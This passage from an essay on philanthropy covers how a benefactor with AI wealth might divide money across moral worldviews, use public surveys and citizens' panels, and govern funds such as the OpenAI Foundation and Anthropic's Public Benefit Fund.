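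His argument from fairness doesn't depend on the gap. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will become rich might well agree that whoever does will also support the others' favourite causes, at least until returns diminish. The rich person would lose about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and everyone else would gain enormously. *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the grantmaker's money, compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to split the winnings. The argument works better for a foundation facing a divided public than for a single donor unsure which moral view is right, because the views she is weighing are not people who could have made such an agreement.

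Diversifying has practical advantages too. A funder with staff in many fields can change direction quickly if its views change, and it can advise donors who do not share its best guess. None of this applies to someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, and Karnofsky did not think such a donor should diversify.

The 2018 update turned the idea into rough shares, or buckets, each with its own standard for grants. At least half of all money would probably go to improving the long-term future and about 10% to "straightforward charity", which meant following GiveWell. Scientific research and policy work would each get at least $50 million a year. Karnofsky thought an equal split between worldviews was blunt and unprincipled, but he preferred even that to one common scale. In his invented example, hen campaigns do 2,500 times as much good per dollar as ordinary health charities, so a funder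 using a common scale gives all the money to hens. If someone then offers a cure for a rare disease that is 1,000 times as good as the ordinary health charities, the funder rejects it, although anyone who takes human health seriously would think that absurd.

Coefficient Giving has since reorganised the worldviews into four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Its *Worldview Diversification* now gives incommensurability as the most compelling reason for dividing money among worldviews, meaning that there may be no shared scale for measuring them. Coefficient Giving divides the money according to how credible it finds each worldview, without a precise formula, and accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard.

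Coefficient Giving's budgets have recently changed a lot, for reasons that have little to do with moral credences. In late 2025 GiveWell reported that Coefficient Giving expected to direct a little over 10% of its 2026 giving to GiveWell's recommendations, close to the old share for straightforward charity. In July Coefficient Giving raised the amount from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expected much more future money from Good Ventures and other donors (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Its spending on AI safety is also on track to pass $1 billion this year, up from $168 million in 2024, which *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* attributes to faster progress in AI and, again, to expected new donors.

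Fixed shares would have prevented both increases, and they have a deeper fault, which is that everyone may prefer a trade. Suppose one manager has $50 million for the long-term future and another has $50 million for people alive today. There is an even chance that researchers will soon find the risk of catastrophe to be high, in which case money for the long-term future does three times as much good as it otherwise would. Money for people today does the same good either way. The managers could agree that $20 million moves to the long-term future if the risk is high, and $30 million moves the other way if it is low:

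| | Fixed shares | With the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term manager, average good done | (50 × 3 + 50 × 1) ÷ 2 = 100 | (70 × 3 + 20 × 1) ÷ 2 = 115 |
| Present-day manager, average good done | (50 + 50) ÷ 2 = 50 | (30 + 80) ÷ 2 = 55 |

Karnofsky proposed deals of this kind in 2018, including some that the managers would have made before anyone knew how large the risks were, but he had not worked out how to identify them in practice. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a looser substitute, which is to move money between options until the last dollar spent on each does equal good, within causes and "sometimes across" them. It also says that some choices between worldviews remain zero-sum.

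### How much the method matters

Rethink Priorities has built tools that apply different methods to the same moral views. Its *How the Donor Compass model works* describes a donor with $10 million who is 20% confident in a view that values the far future and always follows expected value, and 80% confident in a view that largely ignores the most optimistic 2.5% of outcomes. If each view controls a share of the money proportional to her confidence in it, $8 million goes to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio, a fund that works against pandemics. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million.

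This follows from the scores. On the view that trusts the optimistic outcomes, Sentinel Bio scores about 10³¹ and GiveWell about 20,000. On the sceptical view, Sentinel Bio's score is negative, at about −5 × 10²⁹, because the outcomes left after removing the best ones are slightly harmful on average. By these figures, GiveWell would win only if the donor's credence in the optimistic view fell below about 4.4%.

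An older tool from Rethink Priorities simulates a moral parliament choosing among made-up projects. The researchers filled it with delegates to match a survey of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, and then changed only the voting rule:

| Method | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Projects against global catastrophes |
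| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | AI risk and the welfare of shrimp |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp |
| Approval voting | Spread widely, with surprisingly little for standard health projects |
| Shares by credence, or Nash bargaining | Spread most widely |

These results show how the methods behave, but they are weak evidence about which real charities are best, because the researchers chose default figures that gave sensible-looking rankings. They also concluded that, for a group with these moral views, the main uncertainties about facts matter at least as much as the moral ones. When they multiplied the benefits of one project to prevent extinction by ten, the project went from doing poorly to doing well under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting.

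The method a funder chooses also determines how much influence people with extreme views have, such as the Kenyans who told IDinsight that saving one more child should come before any amount of cash. Rethink Priorities notes that such people barely affect the result if the funder uses the median answer, but could have much more influence under expected choiceworthiness or approval voting.

Rethink Priorities uses this approach in its own Cross-Cause Fund, which gave out more than $700,000 in its first round. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* discloses a conflict of interest, in that some of this money went through funds that have also given grants to Rethink Priorities. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the fund runs six methods and averages their answers, weighted by its confidence in each, so that no single method decides everything. But someone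 could also doubt averaging as a method, and the weights are themselves judgement calls. The more useful lesson for a funder is to run several methods and see whether the answer changes, because if it doesn't, the funder doesn't yet need to choose between them.

### Benefits that many views support

A benefactor may be able to avoid the problem by looking for projects that do well on most moral views. Approval voting favours such projects because each delegate approves every option they consider good enough, and the option with the widest approval wins even if it is nobody's favourite.

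A fair test of "good enough" is whether a project beats handing out the same money in cash. Giving $5 to each of 2 million farmers was worth 7,200 healthy years before delivery costs, or 14,400 if the poorest count double. DEMENTIA DATA passes on three of the four views, to which our benefactor gives 40% + 20% + 15% = 75% credence. HENS passes only if hens count, OUTBREAKS passes only if future people count, and FORECASTS fails on all four views.

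Facts about a project can increase the overlap between moral views. Suppose OUTBREAKS also has the 1 in 10,000 chance of averting an ordinary pandemic that we considered earlier, which makes it worth 13,200 healthy years to living people alone. It then ranks first among the four projects whether living people count equally, the poorest count double or future people count, and those views together have 80% of the credence. It also becomes the choice under My Favourite Theory. If the chance is only 1 in 20,000, its value to living people falls to 8,200 healthy years and DEMENTIA DATA again ranks first on the likeliest view. Epidemiologists could study that chance, unlike the moral weight of people who may never exist.

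Karnofsky made the same point in 2018, writing that some work against global catastrophes might be justified by its benefits to the present generation alone. His organisation had also found research that was both among its best options against pandemics and first-rate science.

Claims of overlap deserve some suspicion, because it would be surprising if the best project for people alive today were also the best for people in a thousand years, and a funder who wants to avoid an argument has a motive to believe that it is. Requiring overlap also excludes beneficiaries whom only a minority cares about. Our benefactor thinks there is a 20% chance that HENS is by far the best choice for living creatures, but she will fund nothing for hens if she insists on broad support.

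### Agreeing on the grant but not the reason

A board can also make a decision without comparing its members' values. In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorised agreements, in which people agree on a particular decision without agreeing on the principle behind it. One judge may uphold a ruling because it protects liberty and another because it follows precedent. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in 2021 that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term risks could use such agreements to work together on policy.

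As a small example, Coefficient Giving granted $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations without resolving whether the grant had extra value as worldview diversification. Alexander Berger thinks it has some, while a colleague thinks the ordinary comparison of cost-effectiveness already covers that.

The method works better for trustees who disagree than for one person who is unsure. Trustees can vote the same way for different reasons, but a person choosing alone can't resolve her uncertainty by avoiding the question of what she thinks.

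People with different moral views can probably agree most easily on AI tools and data that serve many purposes. One trustee may back open health data for the patients it could help, another for the science, and a third because poor countries can use it for free. Early detection of disease appeals both to people who want to prevent cholera this year and to people who care about preventing human extinction.

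Agreement becomes harder when the trustees turn to details. Suppose they all want an AI model that designs proteins. Some may want to publish it so that every laboratory can use it to help today's patients, while others may want to restrict access because they worry about engineered pandemics. They now disagree about access, the most important feature of the project, because they never discussed their reasons for wanting the model. Trustees can also agree that weather forecasts and disease detection are both worth funding but disagree about whether to split $1 billion evenly or nine to one.

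Circumstances can also change after the vote. If a cheaper system takes over cholera tracking, the trustees who backed OUTBREAKS for its ordinary benefits will want to close it, while those who backed it to prevent extinction will want to keep it running. The trustees could prepare for this by agreeing at the start on what the grant must achieve each year to continue. If they cannot agree, they are better off finding out before they spend the $10 million.

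## What the public wants and who gets to decide

Trustees who can't agree on a grant could ask the people they want to help. Several organisations have recently asked large numbers of people what they hope AI will do. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it.

### What people say they hope for

Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 for the first round of the Anthropic Public Record. Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Nearly half (48%) chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, and 36% chose helping people with disabilities. Technological progress and making life easier tied for third place at 23%, while therapy and reducing loneliness were among the least popular. Random choices would have given each item about 18%, so the top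 two were clearly popular, but the next two did only a little better than chance.

In December 2025 Anthropic also invited people with Claude accounts to talk to an AI interviewer, and 80,508 of them in 159 countries did. Claude then sorted each person's main hope into one of nine categories. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* gives the results:

| Main hope | Share | Where it was more common |
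|---|---|---|
| Doing better or more meaningful work | 18.8% | Popular nearly everywhere |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% | East Asia (19%) |
| Managing daily life | 13.5% | North America and Oceania |
| More free time | 11.1% | – |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | East Asia (15%) |
| Solving society's problems | 9.4% | – |
| Starting or growing a business | 8.7% | Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, South and Central Asia |
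| Learning | 8.4% | Central Asia (14%) and South Asia (13%) |
| Creative work | 5.6% | – |

Solving society's problems, a category that includes curing disease, was the main hope of fewer than one person in ten. The interviewer asked people what AI would do "for you" if they could wave a magic wand, so most talked about their own lives. The result therefore doesn't contradict the American survey.

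Interviews can also uncover reasons that a fixed list would miss. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, then explained that they really wanted more time with their families. Although therapy did badly on the American list, 16% of those interviewed mentioned emotional support as a benefit of AI. The people who mentioned it were about three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on AI.

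Everyone interviewed already used Claude, and the interviewer asked about hopes before worries. Anthropic admits this may have made the answers more positive. Nearly half of the sample came from North America and Western Europe. About 2,000 people, or 2.5%, came from Sub-Saharan Africa, which has around 15% of the world's population.

A company that surveys people about its own kind of product also decides what goes on the list. Anthropic published results that reflect badly on AI companies, so there is no obvious sign that it hid unwelcome answers. But the choice of list matters even in an honest survey. For example, in the 28-country poll that Aspen Digital used, people chose among the UN's development goals and put hunger first.

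The Pew Research Center asked Americans where AI should have a role. According to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), 74% accepted it in weather forecasting and 70% in detecting financial crime. But 66% didn't want it to judge whether two people could fall in love, and 60% opposed giving it a role in decisions about governing the country. A benefactor can learn from these answers where Americans would accept AI, but not whether they would want anyone to spend $10 million on, for example, weather forecasts for farmers abroad.

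The best evidence from poorer countries comes from a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) survey of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries. It groups countries by their Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. In the low and medium groups, only 14.4% of people had used AI for health, education or work in the past month (Tech Brew's *UN report finds gaps in global AI use and attitudes*, 2025). Yet about two-thirds expected to use it for one of those purposes within a year, and 70% expected it to make them more productive (UNDP's *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low*, 2025). Brookings' *Are we ready to meet the expectations of AI for development*, by the survey's lead author, reports that far fewer people in the richest countries expected to start using AI this way. Use was probably not going to rise more than fourfold in one year,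 but the answers suggest that people in poorer countries would welcome AI benefits that few of them have so far received.

### Why a hope is not yet a priority

None of these surveys listed what the benefits would cost. An American who ticks "curing diseases" is probably imagining a cure, whereas DEMENTIA DATA offers a 2% chance of getting one treatment sooner. A benefactor would learn more by asking people to choose between that chance and a year of catch-up lessons for a million children who can't read, which would cost about the same.

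People's stated hopes for AI also don't show additionality, which is how much extra effort would add to what would happen anyway. Drug companies know that people want cures, so some of the most popular benefits may be the ones companies are already trying hardest to supply.

Counting each person's top three hopes doesn't measure how much they care about each one, so a mild third preference counts as much as the first choice of a man whose wife has dementia. Asking only about hopes can also miss what is most on people's minds. In Anthropic's American survey, 64% worried that people would lose their jobs to AI. That is more than chose any hope, though the two questions worked differently and their percentages are not comparable.

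Many of those who could benefit from AI, including young children, hens and people who don't exist yet, can't answer surveys. A survey of Americans also leaves out the farmers in FORECASTS. Adults can speak for some of these groups, but their own interests may conflict, especially when helping future people would cost them money now.

IDinsight's interviews in Ghana and Kenya came much closer to measuring priorities, because people had to choose between saving lives and handing out cash. But even in a survey like that, people can end up answering a question they have never thought about, and they might answer differently after discussing it for an afternoon.

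### Reasons to ask anyway

One reason to involve the public is legitimacy. A decision is legitimate if people have good reason to accept that whoever made it had the right to make it, even when they dislike the result. Residents might accept a new road that their elected council approved but resent the same road if a rich neighbour built it. Companies that promise to benefit all of humanity give many people a reason to ask for a say.

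Another reason to ask people is that they know things about their own lives that a distant expert doesn't. Before a funder paid to send farmers in Maharashtra more messages, for example, the farmers could have said that they were already getting up to a hundred a month. Asking can also change the values a funder uses. IDinsight's respondents cared more about saving young children than GiveWell's staff did, and GiveWell changed its weights.

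Those weights have since become a political issue. In October 2026 Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a 2010 blog post about his own donations. Olson reports that Amodei had written that an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Funders have to use some such number, but they are in a much stronger position if they can point to the views of the people affected and not only to their own. In this case, the affected people's views might well have changed the number.

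Distrust is a third reason. Only 15% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The figure was 20% for both the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, more people distrusted government (67%) than companies (59%), according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). The results may differ because Pew's question about government concerned its ability to regulate AI.

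Neither survey asked who should give away AI wealth. If the answers also apply to that question, they support leaving decisions to independent experts more than holding a public vote. They also show that people can want an institution involved without trusting it much. In Anthropic's survey, 71% said the government should have a role in developing and regulating AI.

### Expert grantmakers and other charities

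*AI Benefits Post 5* (2020), the last in O'Keefe's series, covers how to govern benefits. He thinks most benefactors lack the expertise to create and distribute benefits well, so they will need a group of experts. This group could be inside or outside the organisation. It could merely advise, make every decision, or make recommendations that stand unless the benefactor overrides them.

An internal group makes sense for a foundation that will make grants for decades, but an external group is less likely to favour projects that help the company, such as an AI tool that also brings in customers. Economists call this risk of favouritism a principal–agent problem, in which someone acting on another person's behalf may have different interests from that person.

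Some evidence suggests that experts can pick good projects. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that those with better scores from expert reviewers produced more citations and patents, even after adjusting for the applicants' past records. But when Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers score 25 applications, all of which had eventually won funding, reviewers of the same application hardly agreed. Experts may be able to tell strong proposals from weak ones but not rank the strong ones. Citations also don't measure years of healthy life, so neither result shows that experts choose what helps people most.

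A benefactor can also delegate by giving money to another charity and letting its staff choose, which O'Keefe treats as a special case of using an outside group. Coefficient Giving does this with GiveWell. Trials of GiveWell's recommended programmes provide good evidence that the money helps people, but they don't compare delegating with choosing directly. Delegation can fail if the charity's priorities drift from the donor's. It also spreads mistakes, because if five foundations rely on the same adviser and the adviser overvalues income by half, they will all spend too much on raising incomes.

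O'Keefe thinks larger benefactors should accept stronger outside oversight. He thinks a benefactor might hand over authority gradually, so that it can experiment freely at first. He also suggests setting aside part of the money for independent investigators. A fund that gives away $1 billion a year and reserves 1% for this would have $10 million to check whether the other $990 million did any good.

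### Panels of ordinary people

Democratic control is much harder for a benefactor who wants to help everyone, because no global electorate exists. States' votes at the United Nations don't depend on population. A benefactor's own government will spend most of its money at home, and many other governments don't represent their citizens. An online poll would miss people without internet access and would be hampered by language barriers and fake identities. O'Keefe suggests groups of randomly selected people as a partial solution, though he asks whether a private benefactor can legitimately invent its own democratic process.

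Organisers of a citizens' assembly typically choose people by lottery, adjust the selection so that the group resembles the population, and pay experts and advocates to brief them. The members discuss the issue, often over several weekends, and make recommendations. A deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, is shorter, and participants answer the same questions before and after the discussion.

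Deliberation can change people's minds about costs, which ordinary surveys tend to ignore. Between 1996 and 1998, electricity companies in Texas held a series of deliberative polls about future power supplies. The share of customers willing to pay extra for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Texas later built more wind power than any other state, though a 1999 law and plenty of wind were also major reasons. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended allowing abortion, and 66% of voters backed lifting the constitutional ban in 2018. Both cases show that a panel's views can carry over into policy, but not that a panel would spend a charitable budget better than experts would.

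An 18th-century theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet helps explain when a panel's majority is worth following on a question of fact. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but only about 16% of the time if each person's chance is 45%. A panel of farmers would probably do better than chance on whether their neighbours would read a forecast, but nobody has much basis for saying whether DEMENTIA DATA has a 1% or a 2% chance of success. People who hear the same briefing also tend to make the same mistakes, so whoever picks the speakers has considerable influence over the result.

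A worldwide panel is possible. In 2021 organisers chose about 100 people by lottery from around the world to discuss climate change online. If seats are allocated by population, a panel of 100 has about 18 members from India and 4 from the United States. An American foundation might be uncomfortable giving such a panel a binding vote, but if the vote isn't binding, the foundation can ignore any result it dislikes.

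In participatory grantmaking, people from the community that a fund serves decide which grants it makes. The closest large-scale test is participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a city's money. Sónia Gonçalves (2014) found that Brazilian cities that adopted it spent more on health and sanitation and had fewer infant deaths. Well-run cities may have been more likely to adopt it, however, which could explain part of the difference.

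Benjamin Olken (2010) ran a randomised experiment in 49 Indonesian villages, which either voted directly on local projects or left the choice to the usual meetings. Direct voting made villagers much more satisfied but had much less effect on which projects were chosen. This is stronger evidence that participation makes decisions legitimate than that it improves them.

Participatory methods fail when only organised groups take part. If 5% of a town's residents vote, and 3% of residents are voters from the same club, that club can decide the outcome. Panel members may also favour groups they know, though a fund can reduce this by making them declare their connections and sit out some votes.

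### Letting recipients choose

Direct payments leave the choice to each recipient. A family that needs a roof can buy one, and the benefactor doesn't have to guess what the family needs. The evidence that payments improve lives is stronger than the evidence for any of the panels. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households in western Kenya, in villages that researchers had picked at random. Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) found that recipients spent more and that their neighbours gained as well. A 2025 follow-up found that infant deaths among recipients' families had fallen by nearly half.

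Cash is much worse at producing public goods. Suppose 2 million farmers each get $5, and research costing $10 million would be worth $15 to each of them. Each dollar a farmer contributes produces $3 of benefit, but that benefit is spread over all 2 million farmers, so the contributor gets almost none of it. Each farmer does better by keeping the $5, even though they would all be better off if everyone paid. A benefactor therefore has to decide centrally on public goods such as open data and outbreak detection.

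Somebody also has to decide who gets the cash. O'Keefe warns that a large benefactor may end up building a bureaucracy to check eligibility, verify identities and settle disputes, as the American welfare state did. Paying everyone avoids much of this. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a similar scheme, a public wealth fund that could pay citizens a share of the returns from AI's growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't settle how to finance the fund.

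### The OpenAI Foundation's overlapping boards

The OpenAI Foundation mostly uses expert grantmakers. Taylor announced in March that Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, would lead its work on disease. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its AI resilience programme. The programme pays for independent tests of AI models, so a co-founder of one of the largest developers helps choose the testers.

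The Foundation's best-known attempt to get outside input was the Nonprofit Commission, a group of advisers that OpenAI set up in 2025. Taylor credits it with recommending the People-First AI Fund. The commission was near the weak end of O'Keefe's scale because it could advise but not decide. Taylor also describes talks with unions, small businesses, economists and community groups about a programme on jobs. The Foundation's first priority, curing disease, matches the American public's top hope, but Taylor announced it before Anthropic published its survey, so the match does not show that the Foundation consulted the public.

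The Foundation's board makes the final decisions, and critics think it is too close to the company. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which opponents of OpenAI's restructuring published in October 2026, points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation had a year to appoint one more director who served only the nonprofit. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. The report card accepts that this met the minimum requirement but argues that it did not fulfil the agreement's purpose. It also alleges a pattern of self-dealing, including OpenAI's business with companies in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, holds stakes worth more than $2 billion.

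The overlap between the boards serves a purpose because the Foundation is supposed to control the company as well as give money away. Olson notes that the Foundation can appoint the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing and can act on it. If the boards were entirely separate, the Foundation might know too little to use its power.

This argument is more convincing about supervising OpenAI than about making grants. A director with duties to both bodies may be slow to sell shares when the Foundation would do better to spend the money, or may prefer grants that encourage people to use AI. This conflict of interest doesn't prove that any particular grant was bad. The $100 million for hepatitis C, for example, pays mainly to get an existing cure to patients. The Foundation could deal with much of the problem by giving control of its grants budget to a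 committee on which the company's directors have no majority.

O'Keefe observed in 2020 that holding philanthropies to account usually depends on state attorneys general, whose oversight has traditionally been weak. However, California's attorney general did get OpenAI to add one director. Whether that changes any grants will depend on how much influence two directors out of eleven have.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

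Anthropic had decided much less about its own fund when it announced the plan. The fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, rather than a charity, so that it could move between different kinds of giving. It could not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. On 21 October EconoTimes found that Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund, who would receive money or when payments would start. Anthropic promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the following months, along with a public benefit report.

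The legal form makes outside checks harder because limited liability companies have to disclose less than charitable foundations, according to the Associated Press. Brian Mittendorf, chair of accounting at Ohio State University, told the AP that payments outside ordinary charity could make the public benefit harder to judge. Anthropic's case for flexibility is reasonable, since American law restricts how charities can pay individuals, but a company can still choose to publish what a charity would have to disclose.

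Because Anthropic owns the fund, control of the company matters. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) explains that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, says that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. A charity's trustees don't have to strike this balance because a charity has no shareholders.

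The trust gives the board some independence from investors, but it doesn't make the board answerable to the public. The trustees appoint their own successors, and nobody outside the trust can vote them out. Formal powers may also be weaker than they look. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls that OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

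Here is how the two bodies compare on O'Keefe's main questions, going by what they had announced by October 2026:

| Question | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the final say? | A board of 11, nine of them also directors of the company | Not announced |
| How binding is outside advice? | Advisory only | Not announced |
| How does the public take part? | A commission and consultations | Company surveys, with no stated link to the fund |
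| Who can check? | State attorneys general and readers of its tax filings | Fewer disclosure rules, though Anthropic promises a report |

Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) describes large surveys and dozens of focus groups. In it, the company promises to publish what it does in response to the public's questions. That would let outsiders see whether the public's answers change anything, but it would give them no control over how money is spent.

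Anthropic has singled out one use for the fund, helping workers harmed by AI, which addresses the most common fear in its American survey. Who would get help, and how much, depends on rules the fund lacks. If its 5% stake is worth $75 billion and it spends a twentieth of that each year, it could pay every American about $11, or a million workers $3,750 each. Paying only the workers would do far more for each recipient, but someone would have to decide whether a translator who lost half her clients to AI qualifies, and whether she would still qualify if she lived in Kenya.

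Anthropic could let its own staff decide which AI benefits to prioritise, or it could appoint an outside panel that includes displaced workers and let the panel's decisions stand unless the company's board publicly overturns them. The board would still have the final say, but it would have to explain to displaced workers, such as translators, why it had overruled the panel.
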